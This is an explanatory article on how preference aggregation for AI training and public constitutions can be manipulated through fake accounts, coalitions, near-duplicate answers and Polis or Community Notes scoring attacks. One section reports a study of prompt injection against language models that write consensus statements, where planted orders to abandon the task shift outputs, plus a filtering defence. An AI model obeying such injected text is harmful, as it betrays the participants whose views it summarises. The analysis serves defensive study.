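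The two results differ in how the developer uses the scores. A survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues in SIGecom Exchanges (2026) shows that, in an idealised setting, Bradley-Terry scores rank answers by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins. Suppose six labelers rank three answers *a*, *b*, *c*, and four rank them *b*, *a*, *c*. Answer *a* wins 60% of its comparisons with *b* and all of those with *c*, so it averages 80%. Answer *b* averages 70%. If the four who prefer *b* falsely claim to prefer *c* to *a*, the average for *a* drops to 60% and *b* comes first.

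The lie helps the labelers who tell it if the developer trains the model to give only the top-scoring answer, but not if the model chooses within each pair in proportion to the votes. In that case the model would choose *c* over *a* 40% of the time, which nobody wants. In practice, RLHF moves a model partway towards the highest-scoring answers, so labelers can still have a reason to misreport.

### Adding fake accounts to these rules

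Both papers take the list of labelers as given. The following calculations, which are not from either paper, add fake accounts to the list and give each one the same weight as a real person.

Suppose the median rule is applied to reports from 100 honest labelers and a manipulator's 20 fake accounts, which all report an extreme liking for headings. The median of the 120 reports lies at the 60th percentile of the honest reports instead of the 50th. If 55 honest labelers dislike headings and 45 like them, the fake accounts make the median weight positive, and the model switches from using as few headings as possible to using as many as possible. If 61 dislike them, the model still uses as few as possible. The same 20 accounts can have this effect on every feature at once, because each feature has its own median. The rule does make each fake account more work to run, because it has to complete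 a labeler's full set of comparisons, but an AI agent could do that work.

Under random dictatorship, one participant in a group of 100 has a 1% chance of deciding any answer. If she adds 20 identities, she controls 21 of 120 and her chance rises to 17.5%. Because she doesn't need a majority, even her first extra account almost doubles her influence. Wojtowicz and colleagues let the developer set each labeler's weight before the reports arrive. A developer who knew which accounts belonged to the same person could therefore split one person's weight among them, but finding that out requires an identity check.

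Strategyproof learning rules are therefore not necessarily false-name-proof, as was already true of majority voting.

Rules that protect every participant from harm can be even more vulnerable. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe one that maximises total value while ensuring that nobody does worse than under a model that chooses at random. If a single fake account reports the exact opposite of the honest labelers' average preferences, whatever benefits them on average appears to harm the fake account by the same amount. To satisfy the condition, the developer has to choose a model that is, on average, no better for the honest labelers than random choice.

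Coalitions can exploit the median and pair-by-pair voting by trading votes. Suppose Ann gives humour a weight of 10 and headings a weight of −1, Bea gives humour −1 and headings 10, and Cal gives both −1. The median weight for each feature is −1, so the model avoids both features. If Ann and Bea each pretend to like both, the medians become positive and the model uses both. If each feature runs from −1 to 1, Ann's and Bea's benefits each rise from −9 to 9, while Cal's falls from 2 to −2. Ann and Bea could not make this trade if there were only one feature.

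### Near-duplicate answers

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) deals with duplicate answers rather than duplicate people. Near-copies are common in RLHF because language models often write the same answer in slightly different words. These copies can change which answer scores highest.

Suppose 60% of people prefer *a* to *b*, 60% prefer *a* to *c*, and 75% prefer *b* to *c*. Answer *a* has the higher average win rate, 60% against 57.5% for *b*. If the developer adds a near-copy of *c*, the average for *a* stays at 60%, but the average for *b* rises to 63.3% because *b* also beats the copy 75% of the time. Answer *b* now has the higher average, although nobody's opinion has changed. A manipulator could exploit this by choosing which answers enter the data, but not by voting alone.

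Procaccia and colleagues correct for near-copies by giving each answer a weight:

w(y) = share of all possible answers that lie closer to y than to any other answer in the data

Two answers are close if the lists of numbers that represent them are a short distance apart. When fitting the reward model, the developer weights each comparison between answers x and y by w(x) × w(y), so answers with many others close to them count for less.

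In one example, the possible answers fill a square with sides of length 1, and the data contain answers at three of its corners, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. A fourth answer, placed close to one of the two weighted 0.375, gets a weight of 0.395. The answer it resembles drops to 0.025, and the other two change only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The two similar answers now share about the weight that the original one had alone.

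The method guarantees that a new answer barely changes the existing scores if it is similar enough to one already in the data. Standard RLHF doesn't guarantee this. Procaccia and colleagues also ran a small test in which OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of Paris and acted as the labelers. Adding near-copies changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art with standard fitting, but hardly changed the scores with the weights.

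The protection depends on how the developer measures similarity, according to the survey in SIGecom Exchanges. A manipulator might be able to reword an answer so that it means the same but is measured as far from the original.

The method doesn't address duplicate labelers. Its guarantee assumes that the recorded votes match the population's real preferences, and fake accounts make that assumption false. If 60 of 100 people prefer *a* to *b* and a manipulator adds 21 votes for *b*, the recorded share for *a* falls to 49.6%. The weights stay the same because they depend only on the answers.

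Two honest people with the same opinions look just like one person with two accounts, so a developer who gave less weight to labelers who vote alike would also discount honest votes. If the developer counted all labelers who vote alike as one person, the size of a majority would no longer matter, which is also the main drawback of false-name-proof voting.

### Weighting labelers by their track record

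A developer who later learns which answer was right can reward accuracy. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose changing each labeler's weight after every round of training:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

Each labeler reports the probability that the first of two answers is better. The error is the difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. The parameter α controls how fast weights fall.

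A labeler who wants to keep as much weight as possible does best by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes it is 70% and reports 0.7, her expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 1, the expected error rises to 0.3.

Hao and Duan (2026) also proved, in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, that as the number of rounds grows, the combined judgment becomes at least as accurate, on average, as that of the best single labeler. They simulated five labelers of differing accuracy. After 500 rounds, the most accurate held over 90% of the total weight. When the platform could consult only one labeler per round, it chose the most accurate nearly 80% of the time after 2,500 rounds.

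Their examples are questions whose answers someone can check later, such as whether a road was congested. Even if the check is wrong with probability ε, a worker's best report is at most ε away from the truth. But no later measurement can establish whether a chatbot should give opinions on tax law.

A developer without such a check could give more weight to labelers who agree with the others. Hao and Duan show that labelers can exploit this by siding with the majority, which gains them influence even if they are inaccurate. Their 2024 paper makes a similar objection to the median, which is strategyproof when labelers care about the result. The paper assumes that labelers instead want the system to adopt their own report, so they report whatever they expect the median to be.

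Fake accounts can also undermine track records. Every labeler starts with a weight of 1, and weights only fall. If labelers who join later also started at 1, one with a poor record could open a new account and have more weight than an honest veteran. A low starting weight prevents this but slows down good newcomers. With five workers and 500 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula gives an α of about 0.053. A newcomer who starts with a tenth of a veteran's weight, and whose average squared error is 0.2 lower than the veteran's, could need up to about 215 rounds to catch up, or about four years at one round a week.

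A patient manipulator could also build up weight in many accounts by answering honestly whenever the developer can check, and then use that weight on questions that nobody can check.

### Paying raters for informative agreement

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that pay each rater according to how her reports compare with those of other raters, for use when answers can't be checked. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists peer prediction, VCG-style payments and strategyproof training among the ways to obtain honest feedback for RLHF.

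One rule pays raters for how often they agree with a peer on the same pair of answers, minus how often they agree when judging different pairs. This is better than paying for agreement alone, which would reward raters for guessing the most popular answer. Suppose the first answer is better half the time, and each rater independently spots the better one 80% of the time. Two honest raters agree on the same pair 68% of the time and on different pairs 50% of the time, so each scores 0.18. A rater who always picks the first answer agrees with an honest peer half the time in both cases and scores zero.

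Colluding raters can beat this rule. Suppose two of them always pick the answer whose first letter comes earlier in the alphabet. Their choices match on every shared pair and on half of the different ones, so each scores 0.5, almost three times as much as an honest rater. One person with two accounts can do the same.

Random matching makes collusion less profitable. If 20 of 120 accounts follow the alphabet rule, a colluder's partner is another colluder only 16% of the time. Her average score is then 0.08, which is less than she would earn by rating honestly. In this example, collusion pays only if more than 36% of her partners are also colluding. But a firm that wants the chatbot to recommend its product would probably accept lower pay for its fake raters.

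The theory behind peer prediction guarantees that honesty is a rater's best policy only if the other raters are honest too and she cares about her average score. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) looked for a rule under which honesty gives a rater the best chance of reaching any given score. Such a rule would matter if, for example, a platform paid a bonus only to raters who scored above a cutoff. They found that no existing rule achieves this without strong assumptions, and designed one that does when a rater's judgment can take only two values.

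Many peer prediction rules also require all raters to start with the same beliefs about how likely different judgments are. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to training and evaluating language models, calls this requirement unrealistic and the biggest barrier to practical use. The requirement is especially hard to meet when raters' values differ. In the example above, a rater whose honest taste is the opposite of everyone else's would agree with them on only 32% of shared pairs and score −0.18. Peer prediction is therefore better suited to asking raters whether an answer contains a mistake than whether a chatbot should give political opinions.

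### Assuming that only a limited share is corrupt

Developers who use corruption-robust methods assume that at most a share ε of the data is corrupt, and aim for training that works reasonably well whatever the corrupt part contains. These methods aren't designed to give people a reason to be honest. Among the examples that Kleine Buening and colleagues list, a method by Mandal and colleagues is designed for attackers who can change both answers and votes, while methods by Bukharin and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues are designed only for flipped votes.

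*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* compares this approach to robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad data points can't ruin. The median is the standard example. If a share ε of the reports is fake, the median can move no further than the honest percentile

50 / (1 − ε)

or the same distance in the other direction. With 20 fakes among 120 reports, ε is one sixth and the limit is the 60th percentile, as in the earlier example. If a third of the reports are fake, it is the 75th percentile, and if half are fake, the manipulator can push the median to either end of the honest range. A rule that isn't false-name-proof can therefore still limit the damage, provided that something else limits the number of fakes.

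This approach treats Sybil identities and coalitions alike because it doesn't depend on who supplied the corrupt data or why. But the developer has to estimate ε, much as with the Sybil share in a vote. If the estimate is too high, the method discounts honest people with unusual opinions as though they might be attackers.

A correct figure for the share of fake votes in the whole dataset can also be far too low for one subject, because a manipulator can put all her fake votes there. To protect a subject, the developer needs a separate limit for that subject.

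## Constitutions written by the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, produced a public constitution with 75 principles, one of which favoured the least scary response. When Huang and colleagues, who ran the exercise, asked the model trained on this constitution for a very scary story about death, it declined. An otherwise identical model trained on Anthropic's own constitution wrote the story.

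### The 2023 process step by step

Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults through the survey company PureSpectrum, aiming to match the population on age, gender, income and region. They screened people with two questions about what they had recently discussed and read about. To take part, people had to pick generative AI both times from lists that also included the economy and social media. Pilot surveys without this filter attracted more spam.

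Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements in a modified version of Polis. They could add statements after casting 30 votes, or after voting on every available statement if there were fewer than 30. The organisers wrote the first 21 statements, basing seven of them on Anthropic's constitution. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per participant. After moderation, 275 statements remained.

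Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups. The researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, a score that is high only if every group tends to agree. They worked down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off, which was not set in advance, at 0.723.

| Step | Who could distort it | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
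| Recruiting 1,002 adults | Someone with several panel accounts | PureSpectrum's checks and the screening questions |
| Writing 21 opening statements | The organisers | A deliberate mix of views, later published |
| Submitting 1,127 statements | Anyone repeating one idea | The 30-vote requirement |
| Moderating them down to 275 | The organisers | Criteria set beforehand |
| Casting 38,252 votes | Fake accounts and coalitions | Recruitment by invitation, and software that chose which statements each person saw |
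| Forming two groups | Accounts with an unusual voting pattern | The number of honest voters |
| Selecting 95 ideas | The organisers, by choosing the limit, and coalitions near the cut-off | A published formula and published votes |
| Merging and rewording into 75 principles | The organisers | Three people who merged statements independently, then agreed on a result |
| Training the model | Anthropic's staff | A fixed training method, the same for both models |

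### How Polis forms groups and scores statements

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard software. The software records each vote as +1, −1 or 0 and fills in missing votes with the statement's average. It leaves out people who cast fewer than seven votes. It then places everyone else on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together, and looks for clusters.

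Polis tries two to five groups and picks the number that separates them most clearly. To stop the display from changing constantly, it adopts a new number only after that number has come out best four times in a row.

For each group, Polis estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement:

P(agree) = (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

The total number of votes includes passes. Adding 1 and 2, called smoothing, sets the estimate to one half when nobody in the group has voted. Group-aware consensus is the product of these estimates across all groups.

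A statement's score is a product that doesn't include group size, so a group of 20 people can lower it as much as a group of 2,000. *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, explains that this is deliberate and protects minorities from the majority. One small group united against a statement can keep its score low even if every other group supports it. The page also warns that scores can vary significantly with the choice of groups.

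### Vetoing a statement with a fake group

Suppose 90% of one group and 85% of the other agree with a statement. Its score is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, so it passes. If fake accounts form a third group in which only 5% agree, the score drops to 0.038.

Eighteen accounts that all vote against the statement are enough to produce that 5%, because (0 + 1) / (18 + 2) is one twentieth. Smoothing offers little protection against smaller groups. A group of three accounts that all vote against the statement would be assigned 20% agreement, which would cut the score to 0.153. Even a third group that never voted on the statement would halve its score.

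The fake group also has to support most of the competing statements. Adding a third group multiplies every statement's score by another factor, so the ranking would stay the same if the group opposed every statement equally.

The attack works only if Polis treats the fake accounts as a separate group. One unusual vote among 275 statements would hardly move them on the map, so they have to differ from both honest groups on many statements. They can do this without weakening the attack by using statements that have no chance of selection. In the 2023 process, one statement put the common good above individual rights and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both failed because the groups disagreed. Fake accounts could agree with both, which few honest voters would do.

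How Polis chooses the number of groups is a bigger obstacle. Eighteen accounts among a thousand would barely change a measure of separation across the whole map, so Polis would probably keep two groups. A larger bloc would have a better chance of forming its own group. The four-in-a-row rule would delay it but not stop it, since the fake accounts' votes would stay the same.

The number of groups can be uncertain even when every vote is honest. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) recalculated the groups in 112 Polis consultations from their final votes and got a different number in 42 of them, usually a higher one. The numbers differ because Polis starts each calculation from the previous result, so the order of the votes can affect the outcome. Gelauff doesn't claim that the recalculated numbers are better. But an organiser can check whether a veto depends on suspicious accounts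 by recalculating the groups with and without those accounts after voting ends.

Fake accounts can defeat a statement near the cut-off even without forming their own group. Suppose 100 members of the second group voted on the example statement and 85 agreed. If Polis places six fake accounts in that group and they all disagree, the score falls to about 0.717 and the statement fails. A more popular statement, with 98% support in both groups, would survive 32 such votes, but 18 fake accounts in a separate group would cut its score from 0.96 to 0.05.

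### Promoting a statement from inside the opposing group

A manipulator who wants to add a principle has to make fake accounts blend in with an existing group instead. Suppose 95% of the first group agrees with a statement but only 70% of the second does. The score is 0.665, which is too low to pass. If the second group has 200 voters and 60 fake accounts join it and agree with the statement, its support rises from 140 out of 200 to 200 out of 260, or 77%. The score becomes 0.73 and the statement passes. If the first group also has 200 voters, smoothing lowers the score to 0.725, which still passes.

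The manipulation works only if Polis places the fake accounts in the reluctant group. If they joined the supportive group, its agreement would rise only from 95% to 96%, and the score would reach 0.673. Forming a third group would also fail, because multiplying by another number below 1 can't raise a score. The fake accounts must therefore vote like the reluctant group on the questions that divide the two groups. Polis can show participants which statements distinguish each group, and a manipulator could use this display as a guide, although organisers can turn it off.

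These figures count only people who voted on the statement, and most participants in 2023 saw only a small part of the list. The 275 surviving statements averaged at most 139 votes each, or about 70 per group if the groups were equal in size. With 70 voters in the reluctant group instead of 200, about 25 fake accounts would be enough.

Participants can't choose which statement to vote on next, which makes both attacks harder. The average participant in 2023 voted on at most 14% of the surviving statements, so a fake account would usually have to cast many more votes than average to reach its target, which could make it easier to detect. In the consultations that Gelauff studied, half of all participants cast 28 votes or fewer in their first session, and only a tenth cast more than 136.

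### Burying a statement with early votes

Polis picks the next statement at random but favours some over others. Gelauff gives the weight as

priority = [(1 − p) × a × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

where *p* and *a* are the smoothed shares of passes and agreements, *S* is the number of votes so far, and *E* measures how strongly the statement separates people on the map. The last factor gives new statements a temporary boost.

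If the first five voters all pass on a new statement, its priority falls to about 1/490 of its starting value, assuming *E* stays the same. Five early agreements would raise it to about 2.7 times the starting value. A few accounts could therefore keep almost everyone else from seeing a rival's proposal by passing on it first. Polis used this formula from 2018 until March 2025, when a software bug gave every statement equal priority. The bug lasted until July 2026.

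The score has no minimum number of votes, so a statement submitted just before closing can score highly on very few. With five votes in each group, all in favour, it scores 0.735, which beats the 0.7225 of a statement with 85% support in both groups after thousands of votes. An organiser can prevent this by closing submissions well before voting ends or by requiring a minimum number of votes.

Missing votes also distort the ranking when everyone is honest. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, took complete approval votes from French election studies, hid some of them, and recalculated the scores. The Polis ranking became noticeably less accurate when fewer than half the votes remained. When they imitated the way Polis chooses statements and left few votes visible, its ranking tended to run opposite to the true one. Those elections had only 12 and 16 candidates,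 so the size of the error may not carry over to 275 statements. But the typical Polis dataset they examined had only 15.5% of the possible votes.

Blair and colleagues propose scores that don't depend on one set of groups. To score a statement, they divide voters into supporters and opponents of each statement in turn, check how well the scored statement does on both sides, and average the results. These scores were much more stable when votes were missing. They should also weaken a veto by one fake group, although the experiments didn't test manipulation. A manipulator might instead submit many versions of one divisive statement, each of which would add the same division to the average.

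### Flooding the list with similar statements

Repeating an idea can also give it more weight in training. If the training process picks a principle at random for each comparison, an idea stated once among 75 principles guides 1.3% of comparisons. Adding four more versions of it, for a total of 79 principles, raises its share to 6.3%. To avoid this, Huang and colleagues merged statements that made the same point, for example turning ten about objectivity and bias into four.

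Editing did not remove all the repetition. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* includes several principles on the need for truthfulness, worded slightly differently, and two against misinformation. If similar principles can survive careful editing when nobody is trying to hide the repetition, a manipulator who gives each version a different emphasis could probably get several through.

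Huang and colleagues report that requiring participants to cast 30 votes before submitting their first statement reduced duplicates and nonsense in 2023. This requirement would do less against AI agents, some of which can complete a survey for a few cents. Moderation was the stronger defence, since it removed about three quarters of the submissions. Exact copies also couldn't fill the 95 places, because the researchers counted distinct ideas.

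A flood of statements can do harm even if none of them wins. The average participant cast 38 votes. If moderators had let 1,000 statements through, that participant would have voted on about 4% of them, and each score would have rested on fewer people. Small and colleagues suggest showing participants similar statements as they type, so that they can vote on an existing one instead. This would help people who repeat an idea by accident, but a manipulator could ignore the similar statements.

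### What the organisers decided

The 95-idea limit came from Anthropic's own constitution. Huang and colleagues chose it to make their training method more likely to work and to compare the two models fairly. The limit also determined how controversial a principle could be, because a higher limit would have let in statements with less agreement.

Moderation involved similar judgments. The organisers removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant, since a constitution can't by itself enable a chatbot to report anything. As a result, participants never voted on whether they wanted such a rule. Small and colleagues acknowledge that moderation can introduce bias and that Polis relies on "benevolent moderators".

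Gelauff's data give some evidence that moderators mainly removed unclear or irrelevant statements rather than opinions they disliked. Among statements with at least ten votes from other people, those that moderators later rejected had 9.3 percentage points less agreement than comparable statements, and most of the gap came from people passing, not disagreeing. The comparison can't cover statements that moderators rejected before anyone voted on them, and a biased moderator would do best to reject statements at that stage.

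Outsiders usually can't check these decisions. Polis doesn't tell participants whether moderators accepted their statements, and its exported data don't record when moderators rejected a statement. But Huang and colleagues published the anonymised votes, the code and a table of merged statements, so other researchers can recalculate the ranking and judge the rewording.

### Language models that write the consensus

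An organiser can also ask a language model to read everyone's opinions and write a statement that reflects the group. In dialogues between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, language models cut the process from months to hours. But participants can include instructions to the model in their opinions, which is called prompt injection. A command to drop the original task and argue for one side easily fits within the 140 characters that Polis allows for a statement.

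Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, tested the attack on opinions from an earlier British experiment, in which groups of about five people answered policy questions. For 62 questions, they replaced one person's opinion with a malicious text. Three small models (LLaMA 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 Nano and Apertus 8B) wrote consensus statements with and without the attack, and another model classified each statement as agreeing, disagreeing or ambiguous. They counted only cases in which the statement written without the attack matched the majority's view, and an attack succeeded if it changed the classification.

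On LLaMA, attacks succeeded 26% to 39% of the time on most topics. Across the models, messages that gave direct orders or claimed agreement was impossible succeeded 35% to 52% of the time, compared with 25% to 32% for messages that used emotional appeals or invented statistics.

Gudiño and colleagues also grouped the results by the British party whose stated policies the change would benefit. On LLaMA, the rate was between 41% and nearly 80% for conservative and unionist parties, and generally below 27% for the others. The other two models showed a similar gap. An organiser who tested a system only with left-wing attacks could therefore underestimate the danger.

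Some of these changes may have been unrelated to following instructions. Each attack replaced an honest opinion, and in a group split three to two, losing one opinion can remove the majority. The success rate also includes changes in a direction the attacker didn't want. Losing one opinion should matter less in larger groups, but in a second test, with 5 to 40 statements by Swiss election candidates, one attack still sometimes worked among more than 30 contributors. The results don't show how well the strongest current models would resist.

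The researchers then built a defence in three layers:

1. A filter looks for malicious texts and deletes them. It caught 99.3% of the attacks and flagged no honest opinions.
2. A private model replaces each remaining opinion with a position, for or against, and a short list of reasons.
3. Additional training rewards the consensus writer for following the majority.

The first two layers cut success rates to between 1.8% and 11.8%, and the third cut them to between 0% and 1.9%. These figures leave out ambiguous statements, which remained much easier to change. The attackers didn't adapt to the defence, and Gudiño and colleagues expect more sophisticated attacks to find weaknesses.

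The defence also makes the system more like an ordinary majority vote. Someone with three accounts can submit three plausible opinions and the model will count them all, so she no longer needs to trick it. An organiser who uses a language model in this way still needs to limit fake identities.

### How OpenAI's survey differed

OpenAI gave the public a narrower role in its August 2025 survey on the Model Spec. Participants had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts that the company had chosen. They ranked four answers to each prompt, explained their choices, and wrote criteria for judging the answers.

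| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 1,002 US adults | About 1,000 people in 19 countries |
| What they judged | Statements, many by other participants | Answers chosen by the company |
| Could they submit rules for a vote? | Yes | No |
| What decided the result | A score, after moderation | Internal review |
| Where the result went | An experimental model | The rules for OpenAI's own models |

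To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the document. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI cautions that the model's earlier training involved human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the document. The figure may therefore overstate how well the document itself matches public opinion.

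A participant couldn't flood OpenAI's survey with proposals or veto one by forming a fake group. But reasoning models read the participants' written explanations to draft changes or to check whether people supported them. Someone could have hidden instructions in those explanations, as in the prompt-injection experiments. OpenAI's staff could still have stopped such an attack, since they weighed each proposal against safety policy and product plans.

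That review also limited what honest participants could achieve. OpenAI was less likely to change its highest-level rules, and it didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. In Anthropic's experiment, any eligible statement with a high enough score went into the constitution, which gave both honest voters and manipulators more influence. Anthropic wrote its January 2026 constitution without a public vote, so fake voters had no vote to manipulate, but ordinary people had no direct say either.

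### When organised turnout is manipulation

Sixty real campaigners can change a score as much as sixty fake accounts. The Computational Democracy Project, which makes the Polis software, argues in *Gaming Polis* that turning up in large numbers is not cheating. It calls a large turnout from one camp "extremely valuable" because organisers may know less about that camp's views than they think, and its members may never have dealt with other people's opinions.

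Polis's makers also say that many ways of gaming it would be trivial to detect in the data, but they give few details for fear of helping attackers. Gelauff excluded only two of 271 consultations over concerns about vote integrity. The small number of exclusions is weak evidence that manipulation is rare, because the public data are anonymous.

The makers' view suits consultations that aim to find out what different groups think. When Taiwan used Polis to discuss Uber in 2015, the organisers deliberately invited both Uber drivers and taxi drivers. The two sides disagreed about whether Uber was sufficiently regulated, but both supported compulsory liability insurance. Aufstehen, a left-wing German movement, ran the largest consultation in Gelauff's collection, with more than 33,000 participants. The movement wanted turnout from one camp because it was asking its own supporters what it should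 stand for.

The objection to coalitions is stronger for a constitution, because the votes decide which rules a model learns. Huang and colleagues recruited a roughly representative sample so that they could draw conclusions about US adults in general. A large turnout from one camp would have undermined that aim, even if every member was real and sincere.

Group-aware consensus reduces the advantage of numbers but doesn't remove it. Suppose two groups of 500 people have voted on a statement, with 90% of one and 20% of the other in favour, giving a score of 0.18. Then 4,000 campaigners join, and 95% of them vote in favour. If Polis makes them one group and merges the original two into another, support in the merged group is 55% and the score rises to 0.52. The statement's opponents no longer have a group of their own, so they have lost most of their power to block it.

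Whether a campaign is manipulative also depends on how the campaigners vote. If a disability charity tells its members about a consultation and they support a rule on accessibility because they want it, that is hard to call manipulation. But if the charity also gets them to vote against their own views on other statements, so that Polis places them in a more useful group, they are misreporting their preferences. The consultation's organiser sees only the votes and usually can't tell which has happened.

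One compromise would be to let anyone submit statements but have only a random sample of the public vote on them. Campaigners could then contribute ideas without gaining extra votes. But small minorities would almost disappear from the vote. A group that makes up one in a thousand adults would have about one member in a sample of 1,000, too few for Polis to detect as a group and protect.

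## Scores that reward agreement across groups

A bridging rule favours items that win approval from people who usually disagree, so a large number of votes from one side should have little effect. Polis's group-aware consensus is one such rule. Another, which researchers have tested more thoroughly, is the algorithm behind Community Notes, a fact-checking programme on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful". X shows a note to the public only if its score is high enough. X publishes the code and, after 48 hours, the ratings, so outsiders can run a copy of the algorithm and test attacks on it.

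### How Community Notes scores a note

The algorithm counts Helpful as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0. It predicts the rating that rater *u* gives note *n* as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general level of ratings, i_u is the rater's generosity, and f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's intercept, which measures the support that the other terms can't explain. The algorithm estimates all these values, including the viewpoints, from the ratings alone. It chooses the values that bring its predictions closest to the real ratings, with a penalty for large values. On X, the viewpoint scale mostly matches political orientation.

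If a rater and a note are on the same side, f_u × f_n is positive. The algorithm then predicts that the rater will like the note, so a Helpful vote raises the note's intercept only slightly. To be published, a note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and it has to pass further checks.

Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty on the intercept works like nine extra ratings that give the note no credit. The penalty on viewpoints is a fifth as strong, so the algorithm tends to explain support by viewpoint when it can. The table applies these figures to an invented note. Every vote is Helpful, the two sides have viewpoints of 0.5 and −0.5, and the raters' own values stay fixed. μ and each rater's generosity are both 0.17, their typical value, which leaves 0.66 of each vote to explain.

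| Helpful votes from one side | Helpful votes from the other | Note's intercept |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.46 |

One vote from the other side raises this note's intercept more than 980 further votes from its own side, and no number of votes from its own side alone would lift the intercept to 0.30. But four votes from the other side are enough to publish the note, so a manipulator who can make four accounts look like opponents doesn't need hundreds of extra votes from the note's own side.

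### Faking agreement between opponents

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) shows how to create such accounts. Each account first rates ordinary notes so that the algorithm assigns it a chosen viewpoint. Accounts with different viewpoints then all rate the target note Helpful, and the algorithm treats their votes as agreement between opponents.

The first phase requires guessing each note's intercept and viewpoint, because the published ratings are two days old. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict both from the note's text. Each account then gives the rating closest to what a person with its chosen viewpoint would give. Suppose an account's chosen viewpoint is 0.4, and the network predicts an intercept of 0.1 and a viewpoint of 0.8 for a note. The formula gives 0.17 + 0.17 + 0.1 + 0.32 = 0.76, so the account votes Helpful. If the note's predicted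 viewpoint were −0.8, the formula would give 0.12 and the account would vote Not Helpful.

In a simulation, 100 accounts each rated 100 notes and aimed for viewpoints spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. They ended up with viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4.

The researchers then took real notes less than two weeks old, because X locks a note's status after that, and counted how many added ratings would push each one over the threshold. Among notes with intercepts below the median of 0.24, fewer than ten ratings were enough for up to 10.7% if the attacker could use viewpoints anywhere from −1 to 1, a range found among real raters. With the narrower range that the simulated accounts reached, the share was 7.0%. In the bottom quarter by intercept, at most 1.0% of notes could be promoted with fewer than ten ratings, and none of the notes with intercepts below −0.05 could be.

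The attack doesn't need precise viewpoints. When the researchers moved each viewpoint by a random amount of up to 0.15, the attack needed at most one extra rating in 99% of cases.

Selvam and colleagues put the cost of promoting one note at $30.50. This covers ten phone numbers at $3 a month, because X requires a verified number, and ten votes at five cents of labour each. It excludes the first phase, in which each of the ten accounts casts 100 earlier ratings. At the same rate, those ratings would add $50 unless the manipulator automated them. X also requires raters' accounts to be at least six months old, so the manipulator must plan ahead, but can reuse the same accounts to attack other notes.

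### When a "Not Helpful" vote helps

Selvam and colleagues also found that a Not Helpful vote can raise a note's intercept. When the raters' values are fixed, scoring a note means fitting a line to points on a graph, one per rater. Each point's horizontal position is the rater's viewpoint, and its height is the rating after subtracting μ and the rater's generosity. The line's slope is the note's viewpoint, and its height at viewpoint zero is the note's intercept.

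Take the invented note with 20 Helpful votes, all from raters at 0.5, and an intercept of 0.24. If a more extreme rater, at 1, votes Not Helpful, the intercept rises to 0.28, whereas a Helpful vote from the same rater would raise it only to 0.25. The Not Helpful vote adds a low point at the far right, which makes the line less steep and raises its height at zero. In effect, the algorithm now attributes less of the note's support to its appeal to that side and more to its quality.

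This happens only when the existing raters have similar viewpoints and the new one is further out on the same side. Even then, a Helpful vote from an apparent opponent usually raises the score more, so the effect matters less as a means of manipulation than as evidence that the score can move against a voter's wishes. Laprevotte describes the reverse case, in which a Helpful vote lowers the score. If a very generous rater has an i_u of 0.5, a Helpful vote leaves only 0.33 to explain, so a note at exactly 0.40 with no viewpoint of its own would fall below the threshold.

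### Asking random contributors

X has deployed a defence that Selvam and colleagues call population-sample filtering. The attack works because raters can choose which notes to rate. X also asks contributors to rate particular notes, and it calculates a second score from those ratings alone. If the two scores differ by more than a set amount, X doesn't show the note as Helpful.

If each contributor has a 1% chance of being asked for a rating, a manipulator needs about 100 times as many accounts to get the same number into the sample. This would raise the cost of promoting one note from about $30 to about $3,000. That estimate comes from a cost formula rather than an attack on the live filter, and it assumes that a note has enough requested ratings. Many notes don't. In one group of 11,498 unpublished notes that Laprevotte examined, only 635 had the minimum of three needed for grading.

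As Selvam and colleagues describe it, the filter can only block notes, so it doesn't bring back a good note that a coalition has voted down.

The 10.7% figure describes the core formula and not the whole of X's system. The study left out several safeguards:

- X looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in the same way, and can discard their ratings.
- It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters.
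- A note needs at least four Helpful ratings from each side.
- Raters can attach tags, such as one for unreliable sources, and many critical tags raise the threshold to 0.50.

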